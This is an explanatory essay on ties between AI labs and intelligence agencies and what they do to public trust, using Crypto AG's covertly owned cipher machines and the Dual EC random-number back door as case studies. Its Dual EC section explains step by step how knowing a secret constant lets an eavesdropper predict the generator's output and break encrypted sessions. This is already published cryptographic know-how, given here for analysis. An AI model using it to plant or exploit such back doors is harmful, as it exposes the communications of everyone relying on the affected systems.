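# Ties between AI companies and intelligence agencies, and what they do to trust

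## The kinds of tie and the three kinds of trust at stake

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their dealings with intelligence agencies, the state bodies that gather secret information, have multiplied. Former officials join the labs, agencies use the labs' models and examine new ones before release, and the labs report discoveries that bear on national security. A tie is any lasting link between a lab and an agency, whether through people, contracts, ownership, testing, shared information or legal compulsion. Outsiders can rarely see what passes through a tie, but they must still decide whether to confide in a chatbot, buy it for a ministry or believe its maker's promises about safety. Makers of cipher machines, telephone companies and suppliers of network equipment raised the same difficulty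 before AI companies did.

### What the agencies do

Intelligence agencies collect information that other states and armed groups want to keep hidden, and report it to their own government. Police forces gather evidence for the courts. Intelligence is less separate from the armed forces than from the police, at least in the United States. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad, is a civilian body. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, is part of the Defense Department, and its director also heads the military's Cyber Command.

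The NSA carries out signals intelligence, which means interception, and also cybersecurity, which in its case chiefly means protecting national security systems and defence contractors. Joshua Rudd, the general nominated to lead the agency, called these its "two core missions" in his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026).

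These missions can conflict. Suppose the agency's mathematicians find a flaw in an encryption method that American contractors, banks and foreign ministries all use. If the agency reports the flaw, engineers will fix it and the ministries' messages will become harder to read. If it keeps quiet, it can go on reading those messages, but any other state that finds the flaw can exploit it too. The choice arose less often when each state built its own cipher machines, because a flaw in a rival's machine did not mean one's own was vulnerable. In his answers, Rudd called the NSA the government's focal point for cryptography in national security systems, and also gave it a central role in overcoming the obstacle that widespread encryption poses to foreign intelligence.

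An AI model can serve both missions at once. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays New York Times reporting on the agency's trials of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA has used it to test the defences of US military networks, and has evaluated how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A company that supplies such a tool may not know which mission it is helping.

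### Six kinds of tie

The most visible ties are through people, such as Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director whom OpenAI appointed to its board in 2024. A former official brings knowledge of what hostile states attempt, along with contacts and old loyalties, and none of this requires the company to share customer data.

Contracts make an agency or its parent department a customer, as in OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Defense One points out that access can mean use of a service the company controls, a copy of the model inside a government environment, or a model supplied for security testing of classified networks. The type of access matters because a company can watch for misuse far more easily on its own servers than on a classified network.

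Investment is a smaller and more unusual tie. The CIA founded In-Q-Tel, an independent nonprofit venture fund, in 1999 to find young companies whose technology the agency could use. German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, reported that the fund receives about $100 million of public money a year and had helped launch more than 800 companies. One was Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. In-Q-Tel names some of the companies it backs but keeps others secret, along with the total it has invested.

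In-Q-Tel gets little control over the companies it invests in. *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, a set of slides by Rubinson (2026), one of the fund's vice presidents, puts its equity investment at $250,000 to $500,000. The fund takes no controlling share but gets information rights or an observer at board meetings. Separate agreements to develop technology can reach $5 million. The same slides list the NSA as a partner of the fund since 2009 and the British and Australian intelligence communities since 2018. In-Q-Tel influences companies more by introducing them to government users, who help reshape the product, and by attracting private investors. Its stakes may grow, since its chief executive told Axios that the fund would concentrate on a smaller number of big bets (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026).

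The Tokyo lab Sakana AI lists In-Q-Tel among twenty investors in a funding round of about $200 million. The lab promises "Sovereign AI" suited to Japan's needs and is expanding into defence and intelligence work. In-Q-Tel's usual equity investment would be at most a quarter of one per cent of that round, too little to steer the lab. A Japanese ministry might still want to know whether In-Q-Tel has its customary information rights.

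Testing lets officials see a model before the public does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian government body, has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The NSA has also had a formal role in such testing since June 2026.

Labs also share discoveries with the government. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Rudd told the senators that the NSA also gives AI companies intelligence about foreign cyber threats.

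Compelled access is data or help that the law requires a company to give a state, often without allowing the company to disclose it. The best-known American power of this kind is Section 702 of US surveillance law, which covers the communications of foreigners abroad. Companies can publish exact counts of ordinary legal demands but only ranges for national security ones. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content, such as the text of conversations, between July and December 2025. It gives a range of 0–249 for all national security demands over the same months, affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* uses a narrower range, 0–99, but publishes it after a one-year delay.

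### Open or secret, free or forced

An open tie can have secret contents, as the ranges show, and it can stop being open. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Secrecy also makes disputes hard to settle, because outsiders have no record to check either side's account against. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. Two days later the agency issued a statement denying that it was "slowing down advances in technology" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).

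Ties can also be partly voluntary and partly compelled. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers offer the government certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment.

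Requests and orders also come from the same government. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* describes OpenAI complying with a request and Anthropic disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 under an export control directive. A company is not entirely free to refuse a request from a body that can issue orders. It is still useful to distinguish voluntary ties from compelled ones, because a voluntary tie is evidence about the company's choices, while a compelled tie mostly reflects the laws of the country where the company is based.

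### Three audiences

Trusting a party means relying on it without being able to check its conduct. Someone who types into a company's website has to trust the company with her conversations because she cannot see who reads the records. She would need little such trust in a model's maker if she ran the model on her own offline computer. Losing trust is not a harm in itself, since the trust may have been misplaced. If a company was passing conversations to an agency, its customers were right to leave. Rudd called transparency "a pillar of maintaining trust", but he made an exception for sources and methods, which are much of what an outsider would need to check.

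Users fear that an agency reads their conversations. The published ranges are partly reassuring. A range of "0-249" could mean no demands or 249, but if the range is accurate, it rules out mass collection through the legal channels it covers. It does not rule out a back door, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows about it read a system that others believe is secure.

Foreign governments fear espionage, and they also fear that Washington could pressure them by withdrawing a service their ministries depend on. The June directive showed that the second fear has some basis. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 before the administration lifted the restrictions.

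A third audience judges a company's safety commitments, its public promises about how it will build, test, restrict or withhold its models. This audience includes legislators, researchers, journalists and the labs' own employees, who fear that a company will set a promise aside when an agency asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says its agreement with the Department of War excludes mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Few people outside the two parties could tell if they had quietly agreed to an exception.

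An agency may also ask for more caution. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, and he called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". Someone worried about dangerous capabilities might agree. A sceptic can reply that a company that becomes more cautious at a private request could also become less cautious at one.

### How far a tie should move belief

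A tie alone does not prove any of these fears. How strongly it supports one depends on how much more common ties are among suppliers that do the feared thing than among those that do not. The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe a real company.

Imagine 1,000 suppliers, of which 50, or 5%, secretly give an agency access to customers' data. Ties occur in 80% of those 50 and in 20% of the other 950. That makes 40 suppliers with both a tie and secret access, and 190 with a tie and nothing to hide. A customer who learns only that her supplier has a tie should therefore put the chance of secret access at 40 in 230:

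(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The chance has more than tripled, yet the supplier is still probably innocent. If 60% of the innocent suppliers also have ties, that adds up to 570 innocent suppliers with ties, and the chance is 40 in 610, or about 7%, barely above the starting point. Testing agreements with CAISI may be close to this second case, because once most large labs have one, we can learn little about any particular lab from the fact that it has one.

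A rarer kind of tie would be stronger evidence. If 40% of the suppliers that give access, but only 2% of the rest, had concealed an agency's ownership, discovering such ownership would raise the chance that a supplier gives access from 5% to 20 in 39, slightly better than even. The starting estimate matters as much. A foreign ministry that starts at 30% rather than 5%, perhaps after an earlier betrayal, would reach 63% on the first set of rates and 36% on the second. The ministry and an ordinary user can therefore react very differently to the same appointment or contract without either reasoning badly.

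The arithmetic has two limits. First, ties tend to come together. A lab with a former official on its board may also be more likely to win agency contracts, so anyone who counts each tie as separate evidence will end up too suspicious. Second, the calculation treats a tie only as a sign of what a supplier already does. A contract can also change what the supplier does later, because the company would lose income from it by refusing the next request.

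### What the measures of trust measure

How much trust people actually lose is a separate question from how much they should lose, and the usual kinds of evidence on actual loss cannot be converted into one another. Surveys record what people say, including people who have never used the product, and the answers change with the wording. Respondents can also say they distrust a company without giving anything up.

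App data record behaviour such as downloads, deletions and time spent, but not the reasons for it. Deleting an app takes a little effort, and a person can reinstall it the next week. A rise in deletions after a contract becomes public may reflect fear of surveillance, anger at the military or a rival's new release, and it needs comparison with the ordinary daily rate. Steady use is also weak evidence of trust, since people may keep using a service they distrust if they find nothing as good.

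Procurement decisions involve larger sums and last for years. A ministry that drops a supplier has usually weighed price, performance and legal duties along with the risk of espionage, and its public explanation may mention only some of these. Laws are even weaker evidence of what individuals believe. A legislature may ban a supplier because of its judgement about a foreign state, or to protect domestic firms. Once the ban is in force, the supplier's falling sales no longer show what customers would have chosen.

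All four measures fit users and governments better than they fit the people who judge safety commitments. This last group is small, buys little, and mostly expresses its judgments through testimony, open letters and resignations.

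## Crypto AG: an encryption company secretly owned by the CIA

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which embassies, ministries and armies use to encrypt their messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly bought the company. It then sold other governments machines whose codes the two agencies could break. The agencies called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

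Covert ownership is about as strong a tie as a company can have with an intelligence agency, and outsiders seldom get to read the owners' account of it. In this case, journalists obtained both a 96-page internal history that the CIA finished in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. Miller (2020) reported the story in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post article that followed a joint investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF. Neither government disputed the documents' authenticity. But the insiders who wrote them were celebrating their own side's success, so the histories are better evidence of what the agencies did than of how much good it did.

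### From a friendship to a purchase

The firm's founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, made his fortune from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a stronger model, the CX-52, which worried American codebreakers. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist, proposed that his friend Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved.

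Accounts of what followed differ slightly. Miller describes a handshake over dinner in Washington in 1951. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who advised the journalists, reports that an American committee rejected the proposal but that Hagelin acted as if it had been accepted. But in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he began quietly selling the new machines to countries on the forbidden list. Three years later the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew his commitment.

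By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA feared that he would die or sell to someone else. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, half each. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register names the owner. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin had used the same law firm and kind of shares since the early 1950s to reduce his taxes. The company's ownership was therefore already obscure, and the sale changed little that customers could see. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, counts the customers that the agencies inherited with the company as a key to their success.

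### How the weakened machines worked

An electronic cipher machine generates a long stream of characters that looks random and adds it to the message. The recipient's machine, with the same settings, generates the same stream and subtracts it. The method is secure only if nobody else can predict the stream. In the mid-1960s, Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

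The simplest case shows why repetition is so damaging. Suppose the same stretch of stream, k, covers two different messages, m₁ and m₂. An eavesdropper who subtracts one intercepted text from the other gets

(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

The stream has vanished. What remains is a blend of two ordinary texts, which a codebreaker can pull apart by guessing likely words.

In 1967 the company released the H-460, an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but a weakness in the design could cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds. Crypto made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everybody else. According to the BND's history, a good weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as a mistake.

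The firm's engineers were harder to fool than its customers. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who joined the firm in 1978, and her colleague Juerg Spoerndli found that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. By the time executives noticed, 50 machines contained it, and the company sold those to banks to keep them away from governments. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, whose standing discouraged the engineers from arguing.

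More than 120 countries bought from Crypto between the 1950s and the 2000s. In 1981 the largest customers were, in order, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the firm because they suspected it had ties to the West.

### Why a Swiss address persuaded buyers

Most of these governments could not evaluate the mathematics inside the machine, so they based their trust on the country it came from. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, explains that companies on Swiss soil have an advantage abroad because Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and other states have little reason to expect a threat from it. Neutrality also let the firm sell to more countries. Hagelin had left Sweden partly because the Swedish intelligence service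 blocked sales to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG (Hagelin) cipher machines* says the firm could trade from Switzerland "with virtually no restrictions".

Neutrality concerns a state's alliances, though, so a buyer can't infer from it who owns a company registered there. It may even mislead the buyer, because an agency looking for cover will prefer a firm that nobody suspects. The GPDel also concludes that a country's trusted reputation attracts foreign intelligence services that want to use it as cover.

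### The warnings, from Buenos Aires to Zug

As early as 1982, Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had leaked secrets to Britain during the Falklands War. The Argentines kept buying from Crypto after Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told them that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler, but that their main Crypto device was "unbreakable".

In a televised address in 1986, President Reagan blamed Libya for the bombing of a Berlin discotheque and described what Libya's embassy had reported to Tripoli. Anyone listening could infer that the Americans were reading Libyan messages. Iranian officials knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. They questioned Hans Bühler, one of the firm's salesmen, at length that year and arrested him in 1992.

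Bühler knew nothing about the owners or the weaknesses. Iran held him for nine months and released him after Crypto agreed to pay $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. The company dismissed him in the spring of 1993, and he took his suspicions to the Swiss press. The BND now feared exposure, and in September 1993 it agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million.

In 1994 Bühler appeared on a Swiss television programme that also featured Frutiger, with his identity concealed. Crypto's chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied on air accusations that he knew to be true. According to the CIA's history, his performance "may have saved the program". The next year the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials had visited the company in the 1970s, posing as consultants. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended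 their contracts. Iran was not one of them and resumed buying almost at once.

The CIA continued the operation alone. By the mid-1990s Crypto was surviving on American money, as encryption moved from special machines to ordinary software. In 2018 its owners split up the business and sold it. The full story became public on 11 February 2020.

### Why most customers stayed

Crypto lost important business because of the warnings. Half a dozen countries left, and three of the five named had been among its four largest customers in 1981. The company had 120 customer countries in all, but that total covers about half a century. This still doesn't explain why most of the others stayed, or why Argentina took more than ten years to leave.

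Skilful denial is part of the answer. Widman could reassure a worried government as one expert to another, and he gave it something plausible to blame. But the claim that his bluff worked comes from a CIA history praising the CIA's own man. Argentina eventually left, so denial seems to have delayed distrust more than it prevented it.

Customers' limited skill probably mattered more. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, and two years later a company representative found them in a warehouse, still in their packaging. Even Switzerland, a capable state with an inside source, struggled. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build in weaknesses. According to the GPDel, the army's signals office took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported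 that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the circuitry did not match the manual. Caflisch and Spoerndli did better because they could examine the design from inside the company. A customer needed that kind of access as well as good mathematicians.

Dissatisfied customers also had no clear alternative. A government that distrusted Crypto still had to trust some supplier, and former officials told Miller that after 1993 the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption firm and propped up a third. Swiss officials told the GPDel in 2007 that many manufacturers built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. A buyer who suspected this might reasonably have doubted that switching would help. This explanation for staying with Crypto is weaker from the 1990s onwards, when strong encryption software became widely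 available.

Replacing the machines was also a nuisance, because a cipher machine is useful only if the other end has a matching one, so a foreign ministry has to re-equip its embassies together. Officials told Miller that many governments, especially poorer ones, never got round to it. The usual explanations fit Iran worst. Inertia explains why a ministry keeps old machines, but not why Iran ordered new ones after jailing the salesman. One guess is that Iranian technicians tested the machines and found nothing; another is that the officials who bought equipment paid little attention to those who hunted spies.

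### What Swiss intelligence knew and ministers did not

The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported breakable machines. The service set out to break them too, and collected technical details and customer lists, which it later obtained with American consent. The GPDel reported in November 2020 that this had been lawful cooperation between services, since Swiss law allowed them to use a company jointly to spy on foreign countries. It also concluded that the arrangement made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did.

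The service's chiefs shared the secret with one or two colleagues at most. When the federal police investigated Bühler's allegations in 1994, they questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm, but could trace its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. The intelligence service told them it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind Crypto. In 1997 the police sent the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive findings, which probably helped it reassure nervous customers.

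Successive defence ministers heard nothing from the service until August 2019. According to the CIA's history, one of them, Kaspar Villiger, learned the truth in the 1990s from a member of parliament who sat on Crypto's board. Villiger told the committee he had no memory of this, the board member denied having known, and the committee could not settle the matter. The committee more easily established a later failure, when the head of the intelligence service refused to accept a written note on the subject in 2017.

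The committee made twelve recommendations. It said the defence ministry should inform the government whenever cooperation with a foreign service involves a Swiss company, and the government should settle in advance which cases it will decide itself. It also said the state should buy no encryption from foreign suppliers, and domestic suppliers should let the state check how they develop and build their products. The army should keep enough cryptologists to do the checking.

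The last two matter more than the ban on foreign suppliers. Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and influence its design. Another Swiss firm did sell them insecure devices. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) cites the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which identified the firm as Omnisec, whose customers included the intelligence services themselves. A domestic supplier is easier to inspect but not necessarily safe, which is relevant to Switzerland's current debate about American suppliers.

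### The successor firms and Switzerland's name

Two companies took over most of Crypto AG's business in 2018. CyOne Security kept only the Swiss government as a customer, and its chief executive was the man who had run Crypto AG since 2001. Crypto International took the foreign customers and fared much worse. It was led by a Swedish entrepreneur who said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement.

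It is hard to say how far lost trust was to blame, because the Swiss government restricted Crypto International's exports, and foreign ministries might have abandoned the firm anyway. The economics ministry suspended its general export licence in December 2019, before the story broke, and in June 2020 the government put off deciding on its individual applications. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that the ban forced the company to cut back its activities in Switzerland. The GPDel found no legal reason for withholding the permits.

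There is even less evidence of damage to Switzerland as a whole. The defence minister told the committee in November 2019 that she saw no risk to the country's reputation, which looks complacent given what the committee later found. A Green politician spoke of "banana republic behaviour". These are opinions, and neither shows whether foreign buyers later avoided other Swiss firms. The cancellations of the 1990s are much better evidence, because they come from the owner's records and customers gave something up by cancelling.

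### What the operation gained and who paid for it

The defence of Rubicon rests on its results. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. US agencies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the hostage crisis in Tehran, recalled that he could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how the Iranian leadership was reacting. When asked whether he had any qualms, he replied, "Zero." The GPDel knows of specific cases in which the decoded messages also greatly helped the Swiss authorities.

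How much this intelligence changed events is less certain. The CIA's history contains little about what officials did with it, and Iran still held the hostages for 444 days. Kornbluh (2020) asks whether officials who could read about human rights abuses had a duty to expose or stop them.

Crypto AG's customers paid for machines that were rigged so American and German intelligence could read their messages. One defense is that many customers were dictatorships, but that applies better to Libya than to Italy, a NATO ally that the Americans also targeted. Other countries could exploit the weakness too. In its history of the operation, the CIA boasts that as many as five or six countries may have been reading the messages, so each buyer was exposed to states it didn't know were involved.

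The secret also put Crypto's staff at risk, because they travelled to sell and repair the machines without knowing why a customer might arrest them. Spoerndli told Miller that he had sometimes comforted himself by thinking that the "good guys" ought to know what dictators were doing, which he now calls "a cheap self-excuse".

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

There is no evidence that any agency covertly owns a frontier lab. Crypto shows that covert ownership can last for decades, but one case doesn't show how common it is. The CIA also had a particular reason to own Crypto, because the machines stood in customers' offices and only someone who controlled the design could weaken them in advance. Chatbot users usually send their words to the company's servers, so an agency could obtain those words with a legal order, without owning the company.

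The case is more useful for judging reassurances. Most of Crypto's employees and board members could have sincerely denied that an agency controlled the company. The strength of an AI researcher's honest denial as evidence likewise depends on how much she is in a position to know. Her denial is still some evidence. Crypto had only about 250 employees, and its engineers kept coming close to discovering the secret, so a lab with thousands of employees would find such a secret harder to keep.

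Swiss officials were safe from Crypto because they could examine the equipment they bought. A ministry that runs an AI model on its own computers can partly do the same by checking that the system sends no data out. Finding a weakness deliberately trained into the model is much harder, and few ministries employ anyone who could try.

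## Dual EC: a weakened encryption standard and the damage to NIST

After encryption moved from special machines to ordinary software, owning one manufacturer no longer gave an agency access to much encrypted communication. Programmers took their methods from published standards, and many of the most influential came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body within the US Commerce Department. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers. One of its four methods, Dual EC, came from the NSA, and whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC in 2013, after documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden pointed to deliberate sabotage.

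NIST's tie to the NSA was open. Congress had required NIST by law to consult the agency on security standards, and the NSA had more cryptographers than anyone else.

### What random numbers do for encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the key without breaking the encryption itself.

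Computers are poor at producing true randomness, so they collect a little from physical events and use a program called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream. The generator holds a secret number, called its state. At each step it updates the state by a fixed rule and computes an output from it, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

Security protocols send some of a random number generator's outputs unencrypted, because the other side needs them and they only have to be different each time. A generator is therefore sound only if an eavesdropper who sees these outputs can't learn anything about its internal state.

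### How Dual EC works, and how the back door opens it

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added by a fixed rule. Adding s copies of a point P gives sP. A computer can find sP quickly even if s has 78 digits, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to find s from P and sP.

The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. Write x(R) for the first coordinate of a point R. Starting from a secret state s₀, the generator computes

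s₁ = x(s₀P), the new state

r₁ = x(s₁Q), the raw output

The generator discards the first 16 of the 256 bits in r₁ and outputs the other 240. It uses s₁ twice, once with Q to make this output and once with P to make the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P). It then repeats the process with s₂.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. From a complete r₁ she can reconstruct the point s₁Q, since the equation of the curve supplies the second coordinate, up to a sign that makes no difference. She multiplies the point by d:

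d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state.

The same calculation works with ordinary numbers. Let Q = 3 and d = 7, so that P = 21. If the secret state is 4, the output is 4 × 3 = 12 and the next state is 4 × 21 = 84. The eavesdropper sees 12 and multiplies it by 7 to get 84, the next state. Anyone could find d here by dividing 21 by 3, but nobody can do that division on the curve, so the eavesdropper must already have d.

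The 16 missing bits hardly slow her down. They leave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of r₁, and *The basic back door*, a page by researchers who studied the generator, explains that only about half of those belong to a point on the curve. For each candidate, she computes the next state and the output it would produce, then compares that output with what the generator released next. A wrong candidate has practically no chance of matching a full block of output.

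A suitable d exists for any such pair of points, but whether anybody knows it depends on how the designer chose them. A designer who picks a secret number e and publishes Q = eP can calculate d immediately. If the designer instead derives Q from a published seed, using a function that scrambles it, there is no shortcut to d. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check how Q was chosen, but the NSA published no seed that would allow this.

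### How the NSA's points became a standard

In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well into developing a standard for random-number generators that did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, according to *Dual EC*, a history by three cryptographers (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). The replacement contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

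In October 2004, John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Dual EC's point Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q openly and had forbidden him to discuss this in public. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen why it mattered. In one of his drafts, he marked the passage on Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "the NSA guys".

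In 2005, Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft researcher, told the American committee about the possible back door. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had already described it in a patent application that January. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices used them. NIST then added an appendix on how to generate other points, but recommended against doing so. Its testing programme certified only products that used the NSA's points, so a company that wanted the certificate could not protect itself by generating its own.

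A second warning came in 2006, when academics showed that the output was measurably biased. The obvious fix was to discard more bits at each step, but the NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten points out that the fix would also have closed the back door, because each extra discarded bit doubles the number of candidates an eavesdropper must try.

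Cryptographers more widely learned of the problem in August 2007, when Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a large conference. They did not accuse anyone of holding d. Three months later, Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, told readers not to use the method "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard. Most academics assumed that nobody would use a method so slow and suspect. But NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products containing it between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014).

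### RSA Security and the ten million dollars

Dual EC survived partly because the company RSA Security made it the default in 2004 in BSAFE, a toolkit that supplied ready-made encryption to other software makers. RSA was an unlikely partner for the NSA because in the 1990s it had led the campaign against the Clipper chip, a government design that would have let officials with a warrant decrypt telephone calls.

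*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported in December 2013 that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default, citing two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. A longer version of the Reuters report, in the Lincoln Daily News, adds that business managers had handled the deal and that many of the company's best engineers had already left.

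RSA "categorically" denied signing a secret contract to build into its products a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST to assess the warnings raised in 2007. Cluley, in *RSA attempts (and fails) to refute claims it helped NSA weaken encryption*, reprinted the statement and pointed out that it never denied taking the money. Menn had not reported that RSA knew of a flaw, and several former employees told him that officials had misled the company.

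The evidence for the payment is fairly good, since two anonymous sources described it and RSA's denial did not address it. There is little evidence that RSA knew in 2004 that Dual EC was weakened. Its defence is much weaker for the years after 2007, when its engineers could have read the attack and changed the default in an afternoon. RSA relied on NIST, which had relied on the NSA, so the approval of all three organisations rested on little more than the NSA's word.

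RSA faced some visible backlash for this. Mikko Hyppönen, of the Finnish security company F-Secure, withdrew from RSA's annual conference and spoke at a rival event instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quoted his open letter, in which he said he did not expect RSA to suffer from its dealings with the NSA.

### Trying the attack on real software

In April 2014, a team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen posted a demonstration of the attack on Dual EC. The next month Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said that no critic had ever generated new points and carried out the attack in real life. The team did not know d, the secret number that links the NSA's points P and Q, so they replaced those points in several software libraries with points whose d they did know. They then used a cluster of 16 processors to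 attack the encrypted connections that protect websites.

Breaking the C version of BSAFE took under three seconds, the Java version about an hour, and Microsoft's library between one and three hours. The times differ mainly because the programs reveal different amounts of output. The C version exposed a full 30-byte block, while the Java version exposed only 28 bytes, which leaves 2³² possibilities to check instead of 2¹⁶. The popular OpenSSL library had a bug that made Dual EC fail its self-test, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL.

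Dual EC may have exposed few people in practice. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) say in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* that it seems to have been used only rarely. But rare use can matter a great deal if it includes the equipment that protects company and government networks.

### The intruder in Juniper's code

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had built Dual EC into its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in the devices' operating system. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software to find out what had happened.

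Juniper had replaced the NSA's Q with its own. It had also assured customers in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output, so that no eavesdropper would see the raw numbers. But the second generator never ran, because its loop was meant to stop when a counter passed 31, and the routine that called Dual EC had already set that counter to 32. The 2008 release that introduced this mistake also lengthened a public random value from 20 bytes to 32, above the minimum of 26 that the attack needs.

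The intruder then only had to replace Juniper's Q with another point, and change a few matching constants, to be able to read traffic that customers believed secure. Checkoway and his colleagues confirmed this by installing their own Q on a real device and decrypting a session using only that session's traffic. Juniper's repair restored the old Q, according to the trade magazine CIO, and nobody has shown whether anyone held the key to that Q.

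Outsiders can take over or steal secret access built for the authorities, though its defenders sometimes argue that it does no harm if only the right agency can use it. At Juniper, an intruder took over the access by replacing a constant in the existing Dual EC code. The secret number d could also be stolen, since it would fit on a slip of paper and Snowden had shown that the NSA could lose far more than that.

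### What is proved and what is inferred

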